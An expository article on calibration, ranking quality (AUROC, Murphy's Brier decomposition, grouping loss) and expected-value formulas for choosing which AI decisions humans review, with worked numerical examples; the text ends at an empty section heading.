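# Model calibration and the choice of decisions for human review

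## What calibration measures and what a reviewer has to decide

A system that reads X-rays, flags payments or answers questions can give each decision a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be the probability that the decision is correct. The system is calibrated if, over many cases, its confidence matches how often its decisions are correct. For example, 80% of the decisions a calibrated system makes with confidence 0.80 are correct. Weather forecasters, statisticians and machine-learning researchers all study calibration.

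Triage means choosing which decisions a person reviews when there is no time to review them all. A hospital or a bank may have staff to check one decision in ten, and wants that tenth to include as many of the errors as possible. Calibrated confidence alone is not enough to make this choice, because calibration describes groups of decisions rather than the individual ones a reviewer checks.

### Confidence and calibration

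Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own decision, which can differ from the probability of the thing it is looking for. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), a study of language models that return a probability instead of text, defines confidence for yes-or-no decisions as max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". If a model puts the chance that a text contains an invented fact at 0.10, its decision is "no invented fact" and its confidence is 0.90.

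*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists several signals that could serve as a language model's confidence score: the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, the confidence it states in its text, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. One of these can be well calibrated while another is badly off, so calling a model calibrated means little without specifying which signal was measured.

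The standard definition in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write Ŷ for the system's decision, Y for the truth and P̂ for the confidence. Perfect calibration means

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A finite record cannot confirm this exactly, since a confidence of, say, 0.8137 may occur only once. The usual way out is to sort decisions into bins of similar confidence and compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of correct decisions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

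ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of decisions, nₘ is the number in bin m, accₘ is the share of decisions in that bin that are correct, and confₘ is the average confidence in that bin. Zero is the best possible value.

Researchers choose different numbers of bins. *Decision Models as Judges* uses ten of equal width, while *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, uses fifteen. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) warn in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that the binned calibration error is only an approximation and can be zero for a miscalibrated model, because too much confidence in some cases can cancel too little in others in the same bin. They also restate the result that no method can accurately estimate the true error from a sample without some assumption about the data.

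### One pile of decisions, three scorers

Take 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer with time for 100. Those 100 reviews are the review budget, the number or share of decisions that people can review. Suppose for the moment that the reviewer recognises every error on opening it. Three scorers are on offer:

- Scorer A gives every decision 0.90.
- Scorer B gives 800 decisions 0.98, and 16 of these are wrong. It gives the other 200 decisions 0.58, and 84 of these are wrong.
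- Scorer C sorts the decisions exactly as B does, but reports 0.999 where B reports 0.98, and 0.90 where B reports 0.58.

A is perfectly calibrated, since 900 of its 1,000 decisions at 0.90 are correct. B is too, since 784 of its 800 decisions at 0.98 and 116 of its 200 at 0.58 are correct. Both have an ECE of 0. C is overconfident by 0.019 in the large group and by 0.32 in the small one, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.019 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.08.

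A reviewer choosing 100 decisions to check gets no help from A's scores. Every decision has the same score, so the reviewer picks at random and finds 10 errors on average. With B's scores, the reviewer picks from the 200 decisions scored 0.58, of which 42% are wrong, and expects to find 42 errors. C's scores rank the same 200 decisions lowest, so the reviewer again expects to find 42.

| Scorer | Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Errors expected in 100 reviews |
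|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 for all 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| B | 0.98 for 800, 0.58 for 200 | 0 | 0.86 | 42 |
| C | 0.999 for 800, 0.90 for 200 | about 0.08 | 0.86 | 42 |

The reviewer finds about four times as many errors with B as with A, although A and B are equally calibrated. B and C differ in calibration but are equally useful for this budget.

C's scores work for this budget because a reviewer who takes a fixed number of cases from the bottom of the list uses only their order, and C's order is fine. The scores would be misleading if they were used to estimate the number of errors or to set a review threshold. Adding up the doubts C reports would give an estimate of about 21 errors in the pile instead of 100, and a standing rule to review everything below 0.80 would send the reviewer all of B's doubtful cases and none of C's.

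C is also easy to repair. Given a record of past outcomes, a technician can turn C into B by relabelling 0.999 as 0.98 and 0.90 as 0.58. Adjusting confidence numbers after training to match observed accuracy is called recalibration. It can't turn A into B, because A gives all 1,000 cases the same confidence number and relabelling can't separate them. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert likewise point out that statistical correction of weather forecasts can in principle always restore reliability, the forecasters' word for calibration, but cannot improve resolution, the ability to separate situations that turn out differently.

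Even B's scores can't separate the 84 wrong decisions from the 116 right ones among its 200 doubtful cases, because all 200 carry the same 0.58. A reviewer who opens 100 of them will, on average, review 58 correct decisions and leave 42 errors unopened in the other 100. The last 16 errors are even harder to find, because they make up only one in fifty of 800 decisions that look alike. Opening a case also doesn't show whether 0.58 was the right number, since the decision is either right or wrong. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of weather scientists, notes that a single probability forecast is hard to verify; the test needs a set of them.

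### Measuring the order

Unlike A, B has discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn correct decision has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

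B has 900 correct decisions and 100 wrong ones, which gives 90,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong decision. The correct decision has the higher confidence in 784 × 84 = 65,856 pairs, and the wrong one does in 116 × 16 = 1,856. The remaining 22,288 pairs are ties, which count as half, so they add 11,144. The total is 77,000 out of 90,000, so B's AUROC is about 0.86. C has the same AUROC because it ranks the decisions in the same order, and A has 0.5 because every pair ties.

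(The half credit for ties, which *Beyond Benchmark Scores* spells out, makes a real difference with scores as coarse as these. The formula in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense counts only strict wins. Read literally, it would give B 0.73 and A zero.)

B has an AUROC of 0.86, but 58 of the 100 errors go unreviewed at a 10% budget. AUROC averages over the whole list, while the reviewer sees only the bottom of it. This is a reason to report the share of errors caught at a stated budget, as *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial question answering, does for budgets of 10% to 30% of the answers. B catches 42% of the errors at a 10% budget and 84% at 20%, but only 86% at 30%, because the third hundred reviews go to the cases at 0.98. A catches 10%, 20% and 30% at the same budgets.

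Selective prediction, a neighbouring field, studies the most confident decisions on the same list. A decision stands only if the system's confidence in it passes a threshold, and the system withholds the rest. Coverage is the share of decisions that stand, and the risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among them against coverage. A's curve is flat, with about 10% of the accepted decisions wrong at any coverage. B's error rate drops from 10% at full coverage to 6.4% at 90% and 2% at 80%.

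*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to use such a curve. An operator can set a tolerable error rate and accept as many decisions as possible, or set the coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. A review budget fixes the coverage. If reviewers have time for 100 of 1,000 cases, the other 900 decisions stand unread, and the operator can choose only which 900. Geifman and El-Yaniv observed in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that an ideal confidence score for this purpose needs to rank cases coherently but need not give true probabilities.

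The curve also shows how many correct answers a model must withhold when its discrimination is middling. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model with well-calibrated confidence, an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Although this result comes from a simulation, the AUROC is at the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they found in published work on factual questions.

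Some real scorers differ in the way that A and C do. *HalluScan* (2026) compared methods for detecting hallucinations, the invented or false statements in a language model's output. The best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083 after its scores were corrected, but its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance. Another method had a much worse ECE of 0.372 but a higher AUROC of 0.638. Where it gave scores between 0.05 and 0.20, between 39% and 69% of the responses were hallucinated. Neither method is a good detector, but on these overall figures, a reviewer working down a list would prefer the badly calibrated one.

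De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, found a larger gap between stated and true probabilities while searching open-source software for security holes. In one evaluation, a model's average stated probability was 0.35, seventy times the true rate of 0.005. They therefore used such scores mainly to order the queue and left the verdict on each candidate to later checks. Poor calibration does not determine how well the scores rank candidates.

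### Where the expectation comes from

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), working at the US Weather Bureau, proposed what is now called the Brier score for probability forecasts: the squared distance between forecast and outcome, averaged over occasions. The score mixes calibration with discrimination, and later work split it into its parts. Brier illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. He wrote that a forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another should forecast 0.3 every time. This constant forecast, which is the same approach as Scorer A's, scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19 (lower is better). Brier also wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are"; one must also know how often the forecaster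 commits to high or low probabilities.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reported that forecasters in American programmes could give reliable, or calibrated, probabilities of rain and of temperatures. The idea of withholding doubtful decisions is nearly as old as Brier's score. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace it to work by Chow in 1957.

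Machine learning adopted both ideas and began treating them as one. Guo and colleagues motivate calibration with a medical example: when a diagnostic network has low confidence, control should pass to human doctors, so the network should provide calibrated confidence. This reasoning is partly right. If a calibrated system gives some cases 0.58, then 42% of those cases are wrong, and they are well worth a doctor's time. But calibration does not guarantee that the system will give any case a low number, and Scorer A never does.

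Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make a similar argument. Of two models that are right 90% of the time, they prefer the one whose confidence tracks its correctness, because that confidence flags its errors, and they attribute the difference to calibration. But A and B are both right 90% of the time and both perfectly calibrated, so calibration can't distinguish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concede this a page later, with the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Yona and colleagues use a similar example, with a constant confidence of 0.6, and conclude that people who evaluate ways of reducing hallucinations should prioritize measures of discrimination over calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, however, consider AUROC, a measure of discrimination, less useful than calibration for deployment.

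The disagreement over whether calibration or ranking matters more mostly goes away once we specify how the confidence scores will be used. Someone reading a single answer has no other scores to compare it with, so they need the score itself to be accurate. But a reviewer with time to check only 100 of 1,000 decisions needs the scores to rank those decisions by how likely they are to be wrong.

### Three questions to keep apart

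- **Are the numbers right?** Of the decisions with confidence 0.80, are 80% correct? ECE is the usual measure, and only a group of decisions can answer the question.
- **Is the order right?** Do wrong decisions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones? AUROC gives the answer for the whole list, and the share of errors caught gives it for a particular budget.
- **Does review help?** Would opening this case lead to a better outcome than leaving it alone, by enough to repay the time?

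The example with three scorers can't show whether review helps, because it assumes an infallible reviewer and treats every error as equally bad. Forecasters have long distinguished a forecast's quality from its value to someone making a decision. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is a high-quality forecast with little value. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies this distinction to the review of language-model outputs. It argues that priority should depend not only on how likely an output is to be wrong, but also on whether a reviewer can still do something about it, how much harm it would do and what resources the review would take. For example, if a doctor opens the most doubtful scan and catches an error, but the patient has already had the right treatment, the review doesn't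 change the patient's care.

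## What the mathematics says about calibration and the order of cases

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into separate parts for calibration and discrimination. These parts precisely define what scorers A and B from the example share and what only B has.

### Murphy's three parts

Write z = 1 for a correct decision and z = 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is then the average of (confidence − z)² over all decisions, and lower is better. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared distances for every possible outcome, which doubles the value when there are two. The 0.42 of his constant rain forecast is 0.21 on this scale.)

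Sort the decisions into groups that carry exactly the same confidence. In group m, a share accₘ is correct and each of those decisions contributes (1 − confₘ)²; each of the others contributes confₘ². Multiplied out, the group's average is

accₘ(1 − confₘ)² + (1 − accₘ)confₘ² = (confₘ − accₘ)² + accₘ(1 − accₘ).

The first term on the right is the group's miscalibration. The second comes from the mixture of right and wrong decisions inside the group, and a new label for the group does nothing to it. If a is the accuracy over all decisions, the second term averages out to a(1 − a) minus the variance of accₘ around a. That gives Murphy's formula:

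Brier score = Σₘ (nₘ/n)(confₘ − accₘ)² − Σₘ (nₘ/n)(accₘ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Murphy called the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is a confusing name, because 0 is perfect and larger values are worse. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, so it is the same for all scorers of the same decisions. In the example, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

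Scorer A has one group, so its resolution is 0 and its Brier score is 0.090. B's resolution is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256, which lowers its score to 0.0644. C has the same resolution, but its wrong labels add about 0.021, so its score is about 0.085. The table adds a fourth scorer, D, which is also perfectly calibrated. D assigns 0.50 to 100 decisions, 50 of which are wrong, and about 0.944 to the other 900, 50 of which are also wrong.

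| Scorer | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Errors expected in 100 reviews | Errors expected in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0644 | 42 | 84 |
| C | 0.0208 | 0.0256 | 0.085 | 42 | 84 |
| D | 0 | 0.0178 | 0.072 | 50 | 56 |

C's Brier score is barely better than A's, although the reviewer finds four times as many errors with C. If C output 1 and 0.99 instead of 0.999 and 0.90, its score would be about 0.098, worse than A's, but the review list would not change.

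Scorer D is as well calibrated as B but has a worse Brier score and a worse AUROC (0.72 against 0.86). Even so, D does better than B when the budget is 100 reviews, though it does much worse at 200. So even among perfectly calibrated scorers, no overall score is enough to determine which one suits a given budget.

The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg worked out in 1983 when such a comparison has a general answer. They separated calibration from a property they called refinement. Of two calibrated forecasters, the first is at least as refined as the second if someone who sees only the first one's forecasts could imitate the second's, randomizing where necessary. B is more refined than A, because anyone who holds B's scores can imitate A by writing 0.90 on everything, while A's scores are not enough to imitate B. The least refined calibrated forecaster always gives the base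 rate, and the most refined says only 0 or 1 and is always right.

A reviewer with the more refined scores finds at least as many errors on average at every budget, because the reviewer can always use those scores to imitate the other list. In many pairs, though, neither set of scores is more refined than the other. B and D are such a pair, because neither does at least as well as the other at both 100 and 200 reviews.

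### What recalibration does to the list

A recalibration f is strictly increasing if f(s₁) < f(s₂) whenever s₁ < s₂. It keeps the decisions in the same order, so the 100 lowest scores belong to the same 100 decisions before and after. The review list, the AUROC and the risk–coverage curve therefore stay the same. Of the three parts of Murphy's decomposition, only reliability changes, because each group contains the same decisions and so has the same accuracy.

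This holds only if the same function applies to every case on the list. Suppose an operator merges B's list with that of a second system, which reports 0.55 for 200 decisions, of which 10% are wrong. Reviewers then see those decisions before B's doubtful cases, which are at 0.58, and find 10 errors in the first 100 reviews instead of 42. Recalibrating the second system raises its 0.55 to 0.90, which puts B's doubtful cases first again without changing the order within either system.

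Recalibration can also lose the order of cases if it gives different scores the same value. Histogram binning, a common form of recalibration, replaces every score in a bin with the bin's observed accuracy. Suppose B's 200 doubtful decisions originally had a range of scores, and that 60 of the lowest-scoring 100 were wrong but only 24 of the other 100. Putting all 200 in one bin gives each a score of 0.58, which is perfectly calibrated but leaves no way to rank them. A reviewer with time for 100 cases would then have to choose at random and would find 42 errors on average, compared with 60 if they reviewed the cases with the lowest raw scores.

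*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) is inconsistent about whether histogram binning preserves the order of cases. It first lists histogram binning and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve, among the methods that leave the accepted cases exactly as they were, but soon afterwards warns that histogram binning destroys the order within bins. The warning is correct, and it also applies to isotonic regression wherever the fitted curve is flat. An earlier version of the work, a chapter of the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), even lists binning among the ways to improve the order. The simplest remedy is to keep the raw score and use it to break ties.

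Temperature scaling, the most widely used method, is a subtler case. A neural network computes a raw number, or logit, for each possible answer and converts these into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant T before the conversion. With two possible answers, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the lead of the top logit over the other. A bigger lead means higher confidence at any T, so the order is safe. With three or more answers, confidence depends on all the rivals at once:

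confidence = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ e^(−Δⱼ/T)), where Δⱼ is the lead over rival j.

Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three possible answers. The first input has logits −2, −3 and −3, and the second has 0, −0.1 and −3. At temperature T = 1, their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now has the higher confidence. The order changes because the first input has two lower-scoring answers moderately far below the top one, and both gain on it as the temperature rises, while the second has one that was already nearly level with the top and had little left to gain.

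Two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures, but this does not prove their claim that such swaps are very rare. In their own example, the curves cross near T = 1.7, and the order stays reversed at every higher temperature. How often real cases swap has to be measured, and their measurements suggest that the overall effect is small.

### The distance to a perfect order

Rabanser and Papernot asked why real systems fall short of a perfect list. They compare a system with a hindsight ranker, which accepts all the correct decisions before any wrong one. If the system is right with frequency a, the hindsight ranker's accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c ≤ a and a/c when c > a. The gap at coverage c is this accuracy minus the system's own accuracy among the decisions it accepts. With a budget of 100 reviews, the hindsight ranker would leave no errors among the 900 accepted decisions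 and B leaves 58, so the gap is 58/900, or about 0.064.

For each input, let q be the probability that the system's decision is correct, given everything in the input. They claim that the gap is never larger than the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the chance, averaged over the accepted cases, that even the best possible classifier would be wrong. A smudged digit may be a 1 or a 7, and the picture does not settle which.
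- Approximation error is meant to capture the limits of the model, which may be too simple to follow the best rule.
- Ranking error is the average q of the cases an ideal ranker would accept, minus the average q of the cases the system does accept.
- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a finite test set of n cases, and shrinks like 1/√n.
- A remainder covers imperfect training and any shift between the training data and the data in use.

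The list of what goes wrong is sensible, but the inequality fails as printed, as a small counterexample shows. In it, a classifier always answers "1". The true chance of a 1 is 0.95 for half of its inputs and 0.40 for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 0.675. The confidence scores rank the inputs perfectly, and the coverage is also set at 0.675, which makes the hindsight accuracy 1. The system accepts all of the better half and some of the worse half, and is right in 80.7% of the accepted cases, so the gap is 0.193. The Bayes noise is 0.141, and the ranking error and the approximation error, as the paper defines it, are both 0. With a large test set and no shift, no other term accounts for the rest of the gap.

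The definition of approximation error is flawed because it compares q with the probability that the label is 1. These are equal whenever the system answers "1", even if that answer is bad, but far apart when it correctly answers "0" on an easy case. The proof has a related mistake. The quantity meant to yield both the Bayes and the approximation terms always averages to zero, because q is by definition the average rate of correct decisions.

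Redefining approximation error as the best classifier's chance of being right minus q makes the inequality hold, but the result is nearly trivial. Bayes noise and the new term then sum to the whole error rate among the accepted decisions, and the gap can't exceed that error rate, with or without a ranking term.

What does hold, exactly and without any inequality, is a split into two parts:

gap = (hindsight accuracy − accuracy when ranking by q) + ranking error

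The first part comes from not having hindsight, and no score computed from the same inputs can reduce it while the decisions stay the same. A better score could remove the second part. Of B's 200 doubtful decisions, one half contains 60 errors and the other 24. If nothing else in the inputs separates right from wrong, ranking by q would leave 40 errors among the 900 accepted decisions instead of 58. B's gap of 0.064 is then made up of 0.044 from lack of hindsight and 0.020 from ranking error, even though its calibration error is 0.

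In experiments that do not depend on the theorem, Rabanser and Papernot measured the area of the gap over all coverages while changing one factor at a time. On artificial data, noisier classes and simpler models gave larger gaps. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, they compared plain confidence with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which relabels doubtful examples during training) and an ensemble that averages five separately trained networks.

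In Rabanser's thesis, temperature scaling almost completely repaired a small network's calibration but barely changed the order of its cases. The ECE fell from 0.142 to 0.008, while the gap went from 0.086 to 0.085. Self-adaptive training left the ECE at 0.116 but reduced the gap to 0.081, and the ensemble reduced it to 0.065. For ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, the gap stayed at 0.033 under temperature scaling and fell to 0.026 with the ensemble.

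The gains of the other two methods are harder to interpret because both change the decisions as well as the scores. The paper acknowledges that, for training methods of this kind, better ranking is difficult to separate from better accuracy. The same problem affects a preliminary test on language models. Moving from a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters to one with 12 billion reduced the gap from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but also raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5%.

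Shift had the largest effect. On photographs from the related CIFAR-10 collection, the gap grew from 0.004 for clean images to 0.106 for the most corrupted ones.

### Different risks behind the same number

B assigns a confidence of 0.58 to all its doubtful cases, but it is wrong on 60% of one half and 24% of the other. Statisticians call this grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to everyone in a group, and 60% of them do have cancer. Even so, everyone in one half of the group could have cancer, and 20% of the other half.

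They start from a decomposition by Kull and Flach, which goes one step further than Murphy's. For the Brier score it reads

expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is Murphy's reliability. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. Irreducible loss is what would remain if the model reported the true probability for each input. B's calibration loss is 0. The two halves have true chances of 0.40 and 0.76 of being correct, each 0.18 away from 0.58, so the grouping loss is 0.2 × 0.18², or about 0.0065. The remaining 0.0579 of B's 0.0644 is irreducible, again assuming that the inputs contain no further information.

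Grouping loss harms triage most when it occurs among the confident cases. All 16 of B's errors at 0.98 could come from a batch of 20 scans made on one faulty machine. B would still be perfectly calibrated. Those 20 scans would be the ones in the pile most worth reviewing, but a reviewer relying on B's confidence would have no reason to open them.

Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes true probabilities, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take cases with similar confidence and train a decision tree on some of them to find regions where the model is more or less accurate. Then they measure accuracy in each region on cases not used to train the tree. If the regions differ by more than sampling noise and the width of the confidence bins can explain, the difference is grouping loss. The method doesn't detect differences within a region, so the true value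 may be higher.

They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as paintings, toys, tattoos or origami, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated overall after isotonic regression but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the other. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on topics missing from its training and no evidence of it on familiar ones. This is fairly good news for systems used on data similar to their training data, although a lower bound near zero can't rule out grouping loss.

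Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this problem by requiring calibration within each of many specified subgroups as well as overall. If "scans from machine 7" is one of the subgroups, and those scans get a score of 0.98 when the model is right on 20% of them, the scores violate the condition, and the correction moves those scans to the top of the review list. Unlike ordinary recalibration, multicalibration can separate two cases that had the same score. It works only for subgroups that someone has specified and that are large enough to measure. If every specified subgroup were 90% accurate, Scorer A would satisfy multicalibration and still be useless for triage.

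A related test is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Rabanser and Papernot, building on work by Gollakota and colleagues, argue that the order must be close to ideal if no such model can predict errors better than the system's own confidence does, and must be poor if one does so by a wide margin. Their proof of the first claim leaves out a factor of 1/c, where c is the coverage. This factor is only about 1.1 at 90% coverage but is 10 at 10% coverage. Another line treats the square of a difference as the difference itself, so the proof does not establish the exact bound.

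The second claim is false, as Scorer C shows. A second model can achieve a squared error about 0.021 lower than C's just by correcting C's two confidence values, which leaves the order of cases unchanged. The comparison is a useful test of the order only if one recalibrates the system's confidence first and then checks whether the second model still does better.

### Whether a single case has a probability

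The argument so far depends on the assumption that each case has a true probability of being right, which statisticians and philosophers have long disputed. A decision about one scan happens only once, so to give it a frequency, one has to place it in a class of similar cases. It belongs to many such classes, such as scans from the same hospital, scans from the same machine, and scans of patients over 65, and each may give a different frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

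*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two views of individual probability, both taken from the statistician Philip Dawid. On one view, only groups have measurable frequencies, and an individual's probability is derived from a group's frequency. On the other, which is usual in machine learning, a model first assigns probabilities to individuals, and one checks them by averaging over groups. The data don't determine the individual probabilities on either view. The paper compares a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God picked half of the days at random beforehand and made rain certain on those. No one could distinguish the two worlds using a record of which days it rained.

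*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It treats whether a unique true probability exists and how to choose a reference class as separate questions.

Roth and colleagues prove that two people with the same data can't go on disagreeing about many individual probabilities, though they don't settle what an individual probability is. Suppose one model gives every decision in a large set a 0.9 probability of being correct, and another gives each 0.6. The actual share of correct decisions must be at least 0.15 away from one of these numbers. That model is refuted, and shifting its probabilities to match the record lowers its average squared error on the set by at least 0.15², or 0.0225. Squared error can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of repairs the two models agree on almost every case.

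A few disagreements remain, say on 1% of the cases. Roth and colleagues suggest giving these more time and expertise, perhaps from a panel of experts. This triage rule does not use low confidence. It also cannot replace a rule that does, because two models that both output 0.55 agree, but the decision is still close to a coin toss.

The review list depends on the chance of an error given what is on record about each case. That chance can be well defined even if every outcome was settled in advance, so the philosophical dispute matters less to a reviewer than it may seem. But it also means that uncertainty is "irreducible" only relative to the record. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual distinction between uncertainty that more training data would reduce and uncertainty that generally remains however much data there is. For a model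 that sees only a blurred scan, the uncertainty caused by the blur is of the second kind. Training on a million more blurred scans will not reduce it, but a second picture of the same patient might.

### When ranking by confidence is the best possible rule

Suppose a system's confidence equals the probability that its decision is correct, given everything known about the case. Suppose also that all errors are equally serious, all reviews take equally long, and the reviewer is equally likely to catch any error. Then reviewing the least confident decisions first finds, on average, at least as many errors as any other way of choosing cases.

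If the reviewer opens a set R of cases, the expected number of errors in it is the sum of 1 − q over R. If R leaves out a case with a higher value of 1 − q than one it includes, swapping the two increases the sum. Therefore, no selection of the same size based on the same information has a higher expected number of errors than the cases with the lowest confidence q. This holds even if errors come in clusters, because expected values add up whether or not the cases are independent.

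Confidence that meets this condition is also calibrated. If every case in the 0.80 group has a true chance of 0.80, the group is right 80% of the time. A model can come close to meeting the condition in practice. The Brier score and other strictly proper scoring rules, including the usual training loss for classifiers, reach their best expected value exactly when the model reports the true probabilities. Training a flexible model on plenty of representative data therefore tends to push both the numbers and the order toward being right. Perez-Lebel and colleagues' results on familiar data are consistent with this. Someone who trusts calibrated confidence to choose cases for review may well be relying, reasonably, on a model that nearly meets the condition.

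Although true probabilities imply calibration, scores can be calibrated without being the true probabilities, so calibration does not establish the condition. Scorers A and B both have an ECE of 0, yet A's scores don't distinguish between cases and B's may mask a faulty machine. A large ECE proves that the scores are not the true probabilities, but they can still produce the optimal list, because for a fixed budget any strictly increasing function of q gives the same one.

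Supporting the condition itself requires checking whether other information still predicts errors once the confidence is known, such as the machine, the hospital, the topic or the network's internal features. Any information that does can be used to improve the list. Finding none strengthens the case for ranking by confidence, but how much depends on how thorough the search was.

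## When a likely error is worth a reviewer's time

The argument for reviewing the least confident decisions first depends on equal stakes, equal review times and equal reviewer skill across cases, conditions that real review work rarely meets. An insurer's staff may handle claims for $50 and claims for $10,000, and judge some kinds of claim much better than others. They have to weigh the money each review would save against the time it would take.

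### The value of a review

For a single case, let p be the chance that the system's decision is wrong, and L the loss from a wrong outcome. Let a be the chance that the reviewer corrects the decision if it is wrong, b the chance that the reviewer makes it wrong if it is right, and c the cost of the review.

If nobody opens the case, the expected loss is pL. If a reviewer opens it, a wrong decision stays wrong with probability 1 − a and a right one becomes wrong with probability b, so the expected loss is p(1 − a)L + (1 − p)bL + c. The value of review is the first loss minus the second:

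V = p·a·L − (1 − p)·b·L − c

A review is worthwhile if V is positive. The table applies the formula to three insurance claims, with losses and costs in dollars. X is a small claim with a low-confidence prediction, and Y is a large claim with a nearly certain one. Z is a damage claim with a blurred photograph, which reviewers interpret slightly less accurately than the system does.

| Claim | p | a | b | L | c | Expected repair | Expected harm | V |
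|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 50 | 5 | 18 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Y | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 5 | 240 | 97 | 138 |
| Z | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 200 | 5 | 10 | 20 | −15 |

A reviewer who starts with the lowest-confidence decision opens Z first, then X, then Y. If the reviewer goes by value instead, they should open Y, then X, and skip Z.

Y's value depends heavily on b, because 97% of such reviews are of correct decisions. If the reviewer spoiled 2.5% of these instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $242.50 and V would be −$7.50. Researchers have measured such repairs and harms in sentiment analysis, and have weighed recovery against disruption in the same way for agents.

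Solving V > 0 for p gives p > (b + c/L)/(a + b). The break-even chance of error is about 13% for X, 1.3% for Y and 75% for Z, so no single confidence threshold suits all three. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a simpler condition: review is worthwhile if confidence is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review.

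If r is the same whether the system was right or wrong, the reviewer is in effect ignoring the system's answer, so b = 1 − a. For Y, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time would then spoil 20% of the correct decisions, and V would be −$1,705. The reviewer in the table also repairs 80% of errors but nearly always leaves a correct decision alone, which is why the review pays. An operator therefore has to measure a and b separately.

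*Who Should Verify?* (2026) uses separate rates for adopting a reviewer's answer when it would repair an error and when it would spoil a correct decision. With separate rates, the gain in accuracy depends on how often the system and the reviewer are wrong on the same case, as well as on their individual error rates. For example, suppose the system is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer in 5%, and the final decision follows the reviewer in 80% of possible repairs and 30% of possible harms. Accuracy rises by 6.5 percentage points if the two are never wrong together, but by only 4 if the system is wrong whenever the reviewer is.

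The cost c includes more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the delay each review causes for other cases, so the chance of error that justifies a review rises as the queue gets longer. Reviews that fail to correct an error also take time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-assistance payments, using a lower and a higher rate at which reviewers corrected flagged errors. When reviewers checked only the cases flagged by AI, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors at the lower rate and 21 at the higher one, with the same AI detection rate.

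### Chow's rule and its assumptions

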